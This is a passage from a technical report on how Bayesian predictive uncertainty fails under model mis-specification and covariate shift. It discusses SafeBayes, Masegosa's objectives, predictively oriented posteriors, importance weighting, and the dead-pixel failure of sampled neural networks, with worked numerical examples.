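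The two variances differ because the posterior's width depends on the curvature of the log-likelihood, while the scatter of its peak also depends on the variance of the log-likelihood's slope, $y-\mu$. Here the curvature is 1 per observation and the variance of the slope is 5. In a correctly specified model, the average curvature equals the variance of the slope, so the Bernstein–von Mises theorem can use a single Fisher information for both variances.

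Correcting this error would hardly improve the forecasts. It would raise the predictive variance at $n=100$ only from 1.01 to 1.05, because nearly all of the missing variance is the between-cluster variance of 4.

### Linear models that concentrate too late

Convergence to the best-in-class model can also take far longer when the model is wrong. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) generated outcomes from four relevant inputs plus noise and fitted a regression that could use up to 50 inputs. They set every input and the outcome to zero in about half of the examples. These points lie on the true regression line, but they make the noise depend on the input, while the model assumes constant noise.

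The hypothesis space contained the true regression function, and the prior gave simple models a substantial probability, but most of the posterior probability went to models with many unnecessary inputs. Up to about a hundred examples, the average squared error of the predictions was about three times that of the best model. When the noise was constant, with the same average variance, the same procedure worked very well. Offering 100 inputs instead of 50 delayed the recovery when the noise varied and made no visible difference when it was constant.

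The explanation depends on the difference between logarithmic loss and squared error. A 1998 theorem by Barron limits how far the total logarithmic loss of the Bayesian forecasts can exceed that of the best single model. This limit grows only with $\ln n$, even when the model is wrong. The theorem doesn't cover squared error. In this experiment, the posterior mixed several complicated models into a forecast unlike that of any one of them. This forecast had a low logarithmic loss but a high squared error.

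As a remedy, Grünwald and van Ommen give the likelihood less weight by raising it to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, called the learning rate:

$$p_\eta(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)^{\eta}\, p(w).$$

The down-weighted posterior is the ordinary posterior at $\eta = 1$ and the prior at $\eta = 0$. The SafeBayes algorithm chooses $\eta$ from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the examples in order, computes the down-weighted posterior from the examples so far, and records the expected logarithmic loss that a single model drawn at random from that posterior would have on the next example. It then picks the $\eta$ with the lowest total loss. If it scored the averaged forecast instead, it would choose values near 1 again, because the averaged forecast already has a low logarithmic loss.

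SafeBayes removed most of the damage. It needed about twice as many examples to reach a given squared error as it did with a correct model, as expected when half of the examples carry little information. With a correct model, it was competitive with the ordinary posterior. But the two authors chose the data to provoke the failure, and they leave open how often it occurs in practice. The failure was weaker when the zero points had a little variance.

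In the two-cluster example, down-weighting the data corrects the uncertainty about the best mean but leaves the larger error, a predictive interval that is too narrow. The posterior variance becomes $1/(1+\eta n)$, so $\eta = 0.2$ gives about $5/n$, which is the correct variance for the best mean. At $n = 100$ the predictive variance is then 1.05, and the interval contains about 50% of outcomes. The posterior still converges to $\mu = 0$, but it needs five times as much data to reach the same variance.

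### Masegosa's argument

SafeBayes aims to make the posterior concentrate on the best single model. Masegosa objects that this concentration is itself the main reason why Bayesian forecasts do badly under mis-specification. His argument has five steps, in which $Q$ stands for any distribution over the weights:

1. Someone who forecasts by averaging over the weights should want the averaged forecast to have a low loss. Its expected logarithmic loss is
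$$C(Q) = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[-\ln \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[p(y \mid w)\big]\Big].$$
2. The Bayesian posterior minimises something else. Among all distributions $Q$, it has the lowest sum of the average training loss of single models and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p(w))/n$. The second term fades as $n$ grows, which leaves the average loss
$$A(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_y\big[-\ln p(y \mid w)\big]\Big].$$
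3. Since $A(Q)$ is a plain average over single models, no distribution can have a lower $A(Q)$ than one that gives all its weight to the best-in-class model.
4. By Jensen's inequality, $C(Q) \le A(Q)$. The logarithm is a curved function, so averaging before taking it gives a lower loss than averaging afterwards. The two are equal only if the models that carry weight agree about the outcomes that occur.
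5. Minimising $A$ therefore also minimises $C$ only if no average of models forecasts better than the best single model.

The two-cluster example fails the condition in the last step by a wide margin:

| Weight on the values of $\mu$ | Average loss of single models, $A$ | Loss of the averaged forecast, $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| All on 0 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Half on −2, half on +2 | 5.42 | 2.05 |

Each of the two outer models predicts poorly on its own because it gives almost no probability to half of the outcomes, but their average is the true distribution. The posterior still moves towards the first row of the table, because the models there have a lower average loss when each is scored separately.

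Masegosa concludes that Bayesian averaging is suboptimal unless the model is perfectly specified, but this is a stronger claim than his proof supports. Suppose the true distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.25, and the model is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The model is wrong, but averaging over $\mu$ would only widen a forecast that is already too wide, so putting all the weight on $\mu=0$ is best for both losses. His proof allows for such cases, and he leaves open the question of when averaging gives a strict improvement.

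His remedy is to subtract from the average loss a term that is larger when the models disagree:

$$C(Q) \;\le\; A(Q) - \mathbb{E}_y\left[\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{w \sim Q}\big[p(y \mid w)\big]}{2\max_w p(y \mid w)^2}\right].$$

The right-hand side is still an upper bound on the loss that matters, but it is tighter than $A(Q)$. Training minimises this bound's value on the data plus the usual penalty for distance from the prior.

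The bound is still too loose for the two-cluster example. The subtracted term is at most about 0.18 times the average of $\mu^2$, while $A(Q)$ rises by 0.5 times that average, so all the weight stays on 0. Masegosa also derives a version with a larger variance term. For regression, his algorithm estimates the maximum in the denominator from the sampled models alone, which gives disagreement between models more influence than the bound does.

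### His experiments with neural networks

Masegosa tested these objectives on networks with one hidden layer of 20 units. In one test, the data followed a sine wave with far more noise than the network assumed. In another, each outcome came from one of two sine waves, which is the two-cluster problem with an input added. In a third, the model was correct. The table gives the test loss for ordinary mean-field variational inference and for the version of his method with the larger variance term. He used that version both to fit a normal distribution over the weights and to train an ensemble.

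| Data | Ordinary variational inference | Masegosa's variational method | Masegosa's ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sine wave, much more noise than assumed | 50.15 | 25.23 | 15.91 |
| Two sine waves | 18.79 | 8.91 | 4.00 |
| One sine wave, noise as assumed | 1.42 | 1.44 | 2.56 |

The reductions in loss under mis-specification are large, but the starting point was very poor. Masegosa gives the noise variance in the first test as 10, but a loss of about 50 under an assumed variance of 1 implies a squared error of about 99, so 10 was probably the standard deviation. Such noise has an entropy of 3.72 nats, and an ordinary network with a variance output could achieve a loss close to that, far below the 15.91 of the best method in the table. Masegosa also describes his methods as closely matching the standard ones when the model is correct. In the last row of the table, this holds for the variational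 version, but the ensemble's loss is more than 1 nat higher.

The gains were smaller on real images. For classifying clothing pictures from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, ordinary variational inference had a logarithmic loss 15% below that of a single MAP network. The loss was 16% lower with his variational method and 18% lower with his ensemble of three networks. The improvements over ordinary variational inference were larger when the network had to fill in the lower half of a CIFAR-10 photograph, with each pixel either black or white. Ordinary variational inference reduced the loss by 3% on this task, his variational method by 9% and the ensemble by 17%. For classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, no variational method beat the single network, but the ensemble's loss was 4% lower. He suggests that the variational methods may have failed here because the prior was badly chosen or the variational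 family was too simple.

The ensemble members started from identical weights and trained on identical batches, so only the variance term could make them differ. But the experiments did not include a comparison with an ordinary deep ensemble, whose members disagree without that term because they start from different random weights.

### Predictively oriented posteriors

Instead of bounding the loss of the averaged forecast, one can minimise it directly. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, define a new posterior this way. The ordinary posterior is the distribution $Q$ that minimises

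$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[\ln p(y_i \mid w)\big] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}\big(Q\,\|\,p(w)\big)}{n},$$

while the predictively oriented posterior minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[p(y_i \mid w)\big] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}\big(Q\,\|\,p(w)\big)}{n}.$$

The second objective differs from the first only in the order of the logarithm and the average. As data accumulate, its penalty vanishes and it approaches $C(Q)$, so its solution approaches the best average of models. In the two-cluster example, that average puts half the weight on $\mu=-2$ and half on $\mu=+2$. The forecast then matches the true distribution, and its 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes.

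Theorems support this for independent data. McLatchie and colleagues call mis-specification trivial if no average of models forecasts better than the best single model, and non-trivial otherwise. Under non-trivial mis-specification and some regularity conditions, their posterior forecasts strictly better than the ordinary one once the sample size $n$ is large enough. If the model is correct, the two differ by an amount that shrinks to zero at a rate of roughly $\ln n/\sqrt n$. Correct coverage in the limit also requires that some average of models equals the truth.

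In the theorems, the data also have less weight than in the formula above, proportional to $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$. With a correct model, the network's parameters then approach the right values at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ instead of the usual $n^{-1/2}$. An ordinary posterior with the same reduced weight on the data would slow down in the same way.

The new posterior changes what the variance split means. In the two-cluster example, the variance of the mean forecasts is 4 and the noise variance is 1. The total of 5 is correct, and by definition all of it is inherent noise, because the true process is known exactly in the limit. The split still counts 4 of it as model uncertainty, even though more data of the same kind would not reduce that figure. McLatchie and colleagues regard the 4 as irreducible uncertainty due to mis-specification. A user who mistook it for ordinary model uncertainty would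 collect more data in vain.

One could also replace the model with a mixture of two normals, which would be correctly specified, so the ordinary posterior would converge to the truth. McLatchie and colleagues respond that a mixture model needs priors on the number of components and their weights, and that its parameters are harder to interpret. Their method keeps the original parameters and determines the mixture from the data. This helps most when nobody knows in advance which kind of mixture to add.

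### What the new posterior does with data

McLatchie and colleagues illustrated the mechanism in a classification experiment by fitting logistic regression to 1,000 points scattered over a square. The label was always 0 in the top-left quadrant, always 1 in the bottom-right quadrant, and decided by a coin toss in the other two. The ordinary posterior concentrated on a single diagonal boundary and gave confident predictions in parts of the two random quadrants. The predictively oriented posterior remained spread over several boundaries, and its predictions were close to the true probabilities.

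Averaging two sharp boundaries, one vertical and one horizontal, is enough to do this. Both give 0 in the top left and 1 in the bottom right. In the other two quadrants, one gives 0 and the other gives 1, so the average is 0.5. The entropy split would then give a mutual information of 0.693 nats and an expected entropy of zero in those two quadrants, attributing all the uncertainty to the model even though the labels there are a fair coin toss.

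In a larger test, the team predicted the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness in several colours, using a regression with 21 coefficients. Redshifts have a long upper tail that the model's normally distributed noise cannot match. Intervals from the ordinary posterior were too narrow at nominal levels above 90%. The new posterior's intervals had much better coverage, and its loss on held-out objects was lower.

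Two smaller datasets suggest that the new posterior could help diagnose a model, since it can have several peaks where the ordinary posterior has a single narrow one. For 5,988 golf putts, the new posterior for the effect of distance on the chance of success had two peaks, and McLatchie and colleagues offer two groups of golfers as a possible explanation. The data cannot confirm this because the golfers are not identified. The dataset gives only one success rate at each distance, and a single group whose success rate follows a curve that is not logistic would produce the same rates. The new posterior also had two peaks for median house prices in 506 districts of Boston, but there the prices themselves have a second cluster at \$50,000, because the records cap all higher values at that amount. Extra peaks are therefore a reason to examine both the model and the data.

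### Losing the simple update

The ordinary posterior after $n$ observations can serve as the prior for the next one, so a new observation requires only one multiplication by its likelihood. The predictively oriented posterior has no such rule. Setting the derivative of its objective to zero gives

$$Q(w) \propto p(w)\,\exp\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid w)}{\mathbb{E}_{w'\sim Q}\big[p(y_i \mid w')\big]}\right\}.$$

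The distribution $Q$ appears on both sides of the equation. A setting of the weights gains probability by predicting well the observations that the rest of $Q$ predicts badly. A new observation changes $Q$, which changes the denominators for all the earlier observations, so the calculation must be repeated with the whole dataset. This is a serious drawback for a system that receives data continuously.

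The computation is also harder. McLatchie and colleagues simulate a set of interacting particles, each one setting of the weights. At every step, each particle moves in the direction that improves the joint forecast of all the particles, with a pull from the prior and some random motion. They write that simple implementations are infeasible for high-dimensional problems and that the method needs careful tuning. A neural network can have millions of weights, compared with the redshift model's 21 coefficients.

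### Tests on engineering models

Engineers often know that their equations leave something out. White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, tested prediction-oriented inference in this setting, using a normal distribution over the parameters in place of particles. They first fitted a straight line to 40 noisy points from the curve $2x^p+1$, increasing the exponent $p$ to bend the curve further from the line. With standard variational inference, the forecast intervals hardly widened as $p$ grew. With the predictive objective, they widened and contained most of the data. They were also wider than the standard intervals when the curve was nearly straight, so a wide interval alone did not prove that the model was bad.

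A reliable estimate of the predictive loss required about 10,000 draws of the parameters. With 100 draws, the error reached about 600%, compared with at most about 20% for the standard loss. The likelihood is close to zero for most parameter values and very large for a few, so a small sample easily misses the values that dominate the average. Large samples can be impractical, because an engineering model may need a computationally demanding simulation for each draw and training requires a new estimate at every step.

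The result also depends on what counts as one observation. In their basic version, White and colleagues treat all the measurements as a single joint outcome and take the logarithm once, which can discard the evidence of mis-specification. In the two-cluster example, the way the joint likelihood of a hundred outcomes varies with $\mu$ depends only on their average, so it cannot be used to detect the two clusters. If the average is 0, the best normal $Q$ has a variance of about 0.095, which is about ten times the Bayesian figure but far from 4. The variance would be the same if all the outcomes came from one normal distribution with mean 0.

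White and colleagues' alternative version scores each measurement separately and adds up the logarithms, as McLatchie and colleagues do. In the straight-line test, it raised the summed variance of the two coefficients from 0.44 to 1.96. They present it as an approximation that ignores correlations between measurements and could therefore harm extrapolation. It seems better for detecting a wrong model, since different parameter values can then account for different measurements.

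They applied the separate version to a simulated contaminant carried by groundwater. The data were 64 noisy concentrations at a single time, and the fitted equation left out dispersion, the extra spreading that uneven ground causes. Standard inference concentrated on wrong values for the water's velocity and the diffusion coefficient, and its intervals missed many of the measurements. The predictive version's intervals covered the data, and its parameter estimates were less biased, although some bias remained in the diffusion coefficient.

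White and colleagues then added an approximate dispersion term with two unknown parameters. This improved the forecasts and made the predictive intervals more informative, but standard inference still gave intervals that were too narrow because the new term did not match the true dispersion exactly.

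## Why shifted test data expose a wrong model

Training fits a model only where the training inputs lie, so a wrong model can do well there and fail badly elsewhere. Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$ plus normal noise with a variance of 0.01, and 1,000 training inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1. The model is a straight line with constant noise and a broad prior. The best line is $x - \tfrac16$, and its average squared bias is

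$$\int_0^1 \big(x^2 - x + \tfrac16\big)^2 dx = \tfrac{1}{180} = 0.0056.$$

This is hard to notice in the training range. The estimated noise variance is 0.0156 instead of 0.01, which looks unremarkable to anyone who does not know the true value. The 95% intervals contain about 95% of new outcomes from the same range, so an overall coverage check passes. Adding a squared term to the model would reveal the problem, because its coefficient would be more than 20 standard errors from zero. But someone has to think of trying that term, and a model with hundreds of inputs has too many possible terms to try them all.

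The line's model uncertainty at an input $x$ is

$$U(x) = \frac{0.0156}{1000}\Big[1 + 12\big(x-\tfrac12\big)^2\Big].$$

At $x = 2$, the bracket equals 28 and $U$ is 0.00044. With the noise included, the predictive standard deviation is 0.126. The line predicts 1.83, but the true mean is 4, so the prediction is off by 2.17, or about 17 times that standard deviation.

| Input | True mean | Line's forecast | Line's error | Line's stated standard deviation | Quadratic model's stated standard deviation |
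|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.83 | 2.17 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.83 | 6.17 | 0.129 | 0.281 |

A quadratic model, which can represent the true function, has a model-uncertainty variance of 0.0087 at $x = 2$, twenty times the linear model's. Its mean forecast there is typically off by about 0.09, as this variance implies. Yet the two models have nearly the same total spread at $x = 2$, so nobody could tell from the spreads which forecast to trust. More data from the training range would shrink both models' uncertainty, but the linear model's error would stay at 2.17.

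### The best line depends on where the inputs lie

If the training inputs lie between 1 and 2 instead, the best line becomes $3x - \tfrac{13}{6}$. Its error is only 0.17 at $x = 2$ but 2.17 at $x = 0$. The relation between input and outcome is the same in both cases.

The best-in-class model minimises the divergence from the truth averaged over the training inputs, so it generally changes when the inputs move. The exception is a correctly specified model, such as the quadratic $x^2$, which has zero divergence at every input and is therefore the best choice wherever the inputs lie. Under covariate shift, a misspecified model is thus fitted towards the best choice for the training inputs rather than for the test inputs, while a correctly specified model still has the right target.

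Shifted test data can also expose a flexible model as wrong. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* studies kernel ridge regression, which fits a function from a large space with a penalty on complexity. If the true function lies outside that space, for instance because it has jumps while every function in the space is smooth, the fit converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, which is generally not the best one for the test inputs. A larger space brings the model closer to the truth and makes this difference smaller, which is consistent with the common observation that very large networks are less affected by covariate shift.

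### What importance weighting can repair

Importance weighting gives each training example a weight equal to the ratio of the two input densities, $r(x) = p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. If $\ell$ is the loss on an example, then under covariate shift

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell] = \int p_{\text{test}}(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]\,dx = \int p_{\text{train}}(x)\, r(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[r(x)\,\ell].$$

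Minimising the weighted training loss therefore gives the best model for the test inputs. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) proves that, as the amount of data grows without limit, these weights are optimal for a mis-specified model, while equal weights are optimal for a correct one. With a moderate amount of data, the best weights lie in between, and the paper derives a criterion for choosing them.

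Suppose 950 training inputs lie between 0 and 1, 50 lie between 1 and 2, and all test inputs lie between 1 and 2. A line fitted without weights has an average squared bias of about 0.51 on the test inputs. The ratio $r$ is 20 for the 50 training examples in the test range and zero for the rest, so the weighted fit approaches $3x - \tfrac{13}{6}$, with an average squared bias of 0.0056.

The improvement is large, but the weighted fit uses only 50 of the 1,000 examples. This is worth it for the line, but the quadratic model would lose 950 useful examples and gain nothing. Ge and colleagues argue that weighting should not be the automatic response to covariate shift. Their guarantee for weighting under mis-specification requires the ratio to stay below a fixed limit.

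Shimodaira also applies the weights to Bayesian forecasts by raising each example's likelihood to the power $r(x)$. In this example the powers add up to 1,000, so the posterior is as narrow as it would be with 1,000 examples in the test range, although there are only 50. Its variance is about 20 times too small unless the user rescales the powers.

Several problems remain even with perfect weights:

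- If every training input lies between 0 and 1, there is nothing to weight in the test range.
- A weighted line is still a line. For test inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2, the best possible line has an average squared bias of 0.089, sixteen times the figure for either half.
- The user needs a sample of test inputs to estimate the ratio, and a few very large ratios can make the fit unstable. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* shows that capping them at a well-chosen level can help.

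Weighting may also have little effect on a large network. The same paper describes an experiment by Byrd and Lipton (2019) in which the weights influenced a deep classifier early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. A network that fits every training example almost perfectly has little loss left to reweight.

### Why training data cannot bound the error under conditional shift

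Weighting relies on the relation between input and outcome staying the same. Suppose this relation changes after training from $x^2$ to $x^2 + c$, and a procedure uses the training data to compute an intended upper bound $B$ on the forecast's error. The training data were collected before the change, so neither they nor $B$ depend on $c$, and a large enough $c$ makes the error exceed $B$.

This argument applies to every method, including a correctly specified model with an exact posterior, and to any amount of training data. Test inputs without outcomes do not help, because the inputs may look the same as before. A bound requires other information, such as a known range of possible outcomes, an assumption about how fast the relation can change, or some outcomes from the new population.

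Test inputs beyond the training range raise a similar problem. A relation that follows $x^2$ up to $x = 1$ and then stays flat at 1 would produce the same training data as before. At $x = 2$, the line would be off by 0.83, and the quadratic model, which predicts 4, would be off by 3, or about 22 of its predicted standard deviations. The quadratic model's uncertainty was the right size in the original example only because the true curve kept following $x^2$ beyond the training range.

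Haußmann and colleagues write that the gap between the training and test relations is typically unobservable, and that methods differ in whether they report more uncertainty under such a shift. They compared four methods on a one-dimensional problem: a Gaussian process, a mean-field Bayesian network, an ensemble trained to keep its members different, and conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from held-out errors. All four had close to the stated coverage inside the training range, but clearly deviated from it when the test included points outside that range.

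### Accurate posteriors and corrupted images

The straight line failed because its posterior was too narrow, but Bayesian networks can fail under covariate shift for nearly the opposite reason. In the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study of image classifiers described earlier, an accurately sampled Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single trained network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. But on heavily pixelated versions that people could still recognise, it scored 44%, against 69% for the single network.

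Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, set out to explain this result. They trained smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested them on corrupted images. The table gives the accuracy of a fully connected network on digits for three ways of handling the weights:

| Test images | Single network (MAP) | Mean-field variational inference | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
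|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Random noise added | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Brightened | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Striped | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method closest to the exact posterior, did worst on noisy and brightened digits. The problem also occurred without artificial corruptions. When convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on photographs of house numbers, the sampled versions were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than a single network. They did best when the digits were only shifted, rotated, sheared or rescaled.

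### Dead pixels

The pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black, with a value of zero, in every training example. The first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weight of such a "dead" pixel never affects a training prediction.

A short lemma in the paper shows what happens to this weight. Let $v$ be the weight of a dead pixel and $u$ all the other weights, and let the prior treat them as independent, so that $p(u,v) = p(u)\,p(v)$. The likelihood does not depend on $v$, and therefore

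$$p(u,v \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid u)\,p(u)}{p(D)}\; p(v) = p(u \mid D)\,p(v).$$

The posterior of $v$ equals its prior, however many training images there are. MAP training instead sets $v$ to its most probable value under the prior, which is normally zero.

The posterior draws and the MAP network have different weights on the dead pixels, but this affects their outputs only when a dead pixel is nonzero. Suppose the prior variance of each weight is 0.01, as in the MNIST experiments, and a corruption raises 100 dead pixels from 0 to 3. The input to each first-layer unit then changes by an amount that varies across posterior draws with variance $100 \times 3^2 \times 0.01 = 9$. In the MAP network, the input to these units does not change.

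In a model that is linear in its weights, these random changes average to zero, so the mean forecast stays the same and only the spread grows. Most networks are not linear. Their units typically use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A unit whose input is −1 on a clean image outputs zero, but after the corruption its output averages 0.76 over the draws. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, if a dead pixel is bright enough, the class predicted by an individual draw does not depend on the rest of the image.

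The same argument applies to any linear dependence among the inputs. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in training, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, so the difference keeps its prior spread. Noise that changes the two pixels by different amounts then makes the prediction depend on this unconstrained difference. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, only dependencies within small patches matter.

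Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to the digits along particular directions. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation in the training images badly hurt the sampled network's performance but not the MAP network's. The two networks were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. These results are good evidence for the mechanism in digit classifiers. The explanation is supported more by analogy for the pixelated photographs, because the study did not trace that failure to particular directions in the large network.

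Ensembles avoid the problem because their members are MAP networks, and Monte Carlo dropout mostly avoids it for a similar reason. Mean-field inference is protected from most linear dependencies because it usually cannot represent a direction that mixes several weights and is independent of all other directions. It is not protected from a dead pixel, because it can match that pixel's weight to the prior exactly. Ordinary networks also start training from small weights, which helps explain why they stayed robust even without a penalty on large weights.

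### Priors that follow the data

Izmailov and colleagues propose to give the first-layer weights little freedom in directions where the training inputs do not vary. Their EmpCov prior (for "empirical covariance") is

$$p(w^{1}) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^{\mathsf T},$$

for inputs with their average subtracted, where $w^1$ holds the weights from the inputs to one unit. The prior variance along each direction grows with the variance of the data in that direction. For a dead pixel it is only the small constant $\epsilon$. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

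EmpCov raised the accuracy of a sampled convolutional network on noisy digits from 32.7% to 58.3%. On CIFAR-10 it made the sampled network competitive with deep ensembles overall, although a single MAP network still did better on images with altered contrast. EmpCov hardly helped with brightened or foggy digits, where the problem has a separate cause. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel shifts a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of the filter's weights, and a large negative shift can switch off the units that follow. A second prior, SumFilter, favours filters whose weights sum to about zero. It greatly improved accuracy on brightened and foggy digits but did not help against random noise.

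EmpCov is based on the assumption that directions with little variation in training are unimportant, so it gives the weights more freedom along directions with a lot of variation. This can reduce accuracy. In one test, ten pixels in each training image revealed the digit's class, but the test images lacked these clues. EmpCov lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%, because these pixels varied a lot in training.

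### Whether the dead-pixel failure is mis-specification

Masegosa and others studied failures in which the posterior of a wrong model concentrates. Izmailov and colleagues say their case is different, because the hypothesis space contains a good solution, the MAP network, but the posterior fails to concentrate. Under this report's definition, the failure also does not depend on mis-specification, because it could occur even if some setting of the weights matched the truth exactly.

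The failure is consistent with the theorem by Ge and colleagues on correct models under covariate shift, because their bound contains the inverse of the training population's Fisher information matrix. If changing the weights in some direction never affects a training prediction, the Fisher information in that direction is zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Izmailov and colleagues argue that good uncertainty estimates should not express near-total ignorance about an image that is still easy to recognise, even if disagreement between the sampled network's draws can serve as a warning. In their measurements, the sampled networks' probabilities were on average better than a single network's under corruption, but much worse than a deep ensemble's when the corruption was strong.

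### The prior sets the uncertainty far from the data

The dead pixel is an extreme example of a more general point. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) conclude that Bayes' rule does not guarantee that an exact posterior will show high uncertainty at unfamiliar inputs. They imagine a model with only two hypotheses, which give different predictions at every input. A modest amount of data from a small region settles which one is right, and the uncertainty then disappears everywhere, including in regions with no data.

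What matters is how strongly the prior links the forecasts at different inputs. In a Gaussian process, a function called the kernel, $k(x,x')$, gives the prior covariance between the forecasts at $x$ and $x'$. After one observation at $x_1$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the model uncertainty at $x$ is

$$U(x) = k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose $x_1 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. A straight line through the origin has the kernel $k(x,x') = xx'$. The RBF kernel, a common choice for smooth functions, is $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$. Both give a prior variance of 1 at $x = 1$ and a model uncertainty of 0.01 there after the observation. At $x = 4$, the line's uncertainty is 0.16, a hundredth of its prior value of 16. The RBF kernel's uncertainty there is 1, the same as its prior value, because the covariance decreases with distance.

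Very wide Bayesian networks behave like Gaussian processes, with a kernel that depends on the type of unit. D'Angelo and Henning found that the kernel of ReLU networks does not fade with distance as the RBF kernel does, and that the resulting uncertainty followed the training data poorly. Networks of ordinary width, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, behaved much the same way, so poor approximation of the posterior was not the cause. In a test with handwritten digits, one familiar digit received much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing. Networks with cosine units behaved much like the RBF kernel on simple problems.

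The prior on the weights also matters. In one regression, the same network fitted the data well under two different priors, but its uncertainties away from the data differed vastly. Cervera and colleagues explain that training on the likelihood calibrates uncertainty only where there are data, so uncertainty elsewhere is arbitrary.

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good forecasts and high uncertainty at unfamiliar inputs can conflict. They fitted periodic data with the RBF kernel and with a kernel that assumes periodicity. The periodic kernel explained the training data better and had about half the squared error on held-out data, although the margins of error overlap. But its predictions stayed confident far outside the range of the data. This confidence is justified if the pattern continues and badly wrong if it stops, as with the quadratic model at $x = 2$.

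### Tests and replies from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) support the claim about priors. The training data formed separate clusters along a line. With a ReLU network as the prior, an ensemble became confident in the gaps between clusters even though its predictions there were inaccurate. Random ReLU networks tend to produce simple functions, so fitting them at the clusters also removes most of their variation in between. The ensemble stayed uncertain in the gaps when the prior was built from random features, because the values of such a prior at distant inputs are nearly unrelated. The correlations between the stated uncertainty and the actual error improved less clearly.

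The way a network stores its weights can also affect its uncertainty outside the training range. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compares a network with full weight matrices to one that builds each matrix from two thin ones, which cuts the number of parameters by 65%. After both were trained on the same 1,024 examples, the smaller network had an uncertainty band of 0.094 outside the training range, compared with 0.048 for the full one. The paper counts the wider, more cautious band as an improvement, but only a comparison with the actual errors can show whether it is more accurate.

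Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that Bayesian scores were better than the corresponding non-Bayesian ones at recognising unfamiliar images when there were 5,000 training images or fewer. Izmailov and colleagues, by contrast, found that with only 50 training digits, a sampled network classified 53% of test digits correctly, against 66% for a single network. These results are compatible because disagreement between posterior draws can harm classification but still help identify unfamiliar images.

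*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) puts the prior on the distribution that produces the data instead of on the weights. This is meant to preserve uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data, where variational networks often understate it. The user still has to supply a base distribution that describes what unseen data might look like, so the method still depends on an assumption about the gaps, though one that may be easier to examine.

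Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let the prior depend on the test input itself. In the usual approach a new input has no effect on the posterior, however strange it is. Their main example is close to the dead pixel: a classifier with two inputs, one of which never varies in training, so the data say almost nothing about its coefficient. For two classes, their prior includes the factor

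$$p(1 \mid x^*, w)\; p(0 \mid x^*, w)$$

for the new input $x^*$, and a similar factor for each training input. The factor is largest when the forecast is an even split. Other things being equal, weights that forecast 0.5 at the new input have about 25 times the prior density of weights that forecast 0.99. At familiar inputs the labels can outweigh this preference, while at unfamiliar ones there may be nothing to oppose it.

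Slavutsky and Blei object to methods that measure only the distance to the training data, because a larger distance does not always mean a larger error. A classifier trained only near the boundary between two classes may do well on extreme inputs, while one trained only on extreme inputs may do badly near the boundary. Their method learns how shifts affect its forecasts from small random subsamples of the training set, whose inputs differ somewhat from the whole. They report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods on artificial and real data. But a pixel that is black in every training image is also black in every subsample, so the subsamples never include the shift that makes dead pixels harmful.

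## An estimate of all three sources in Uber's trip forecasts

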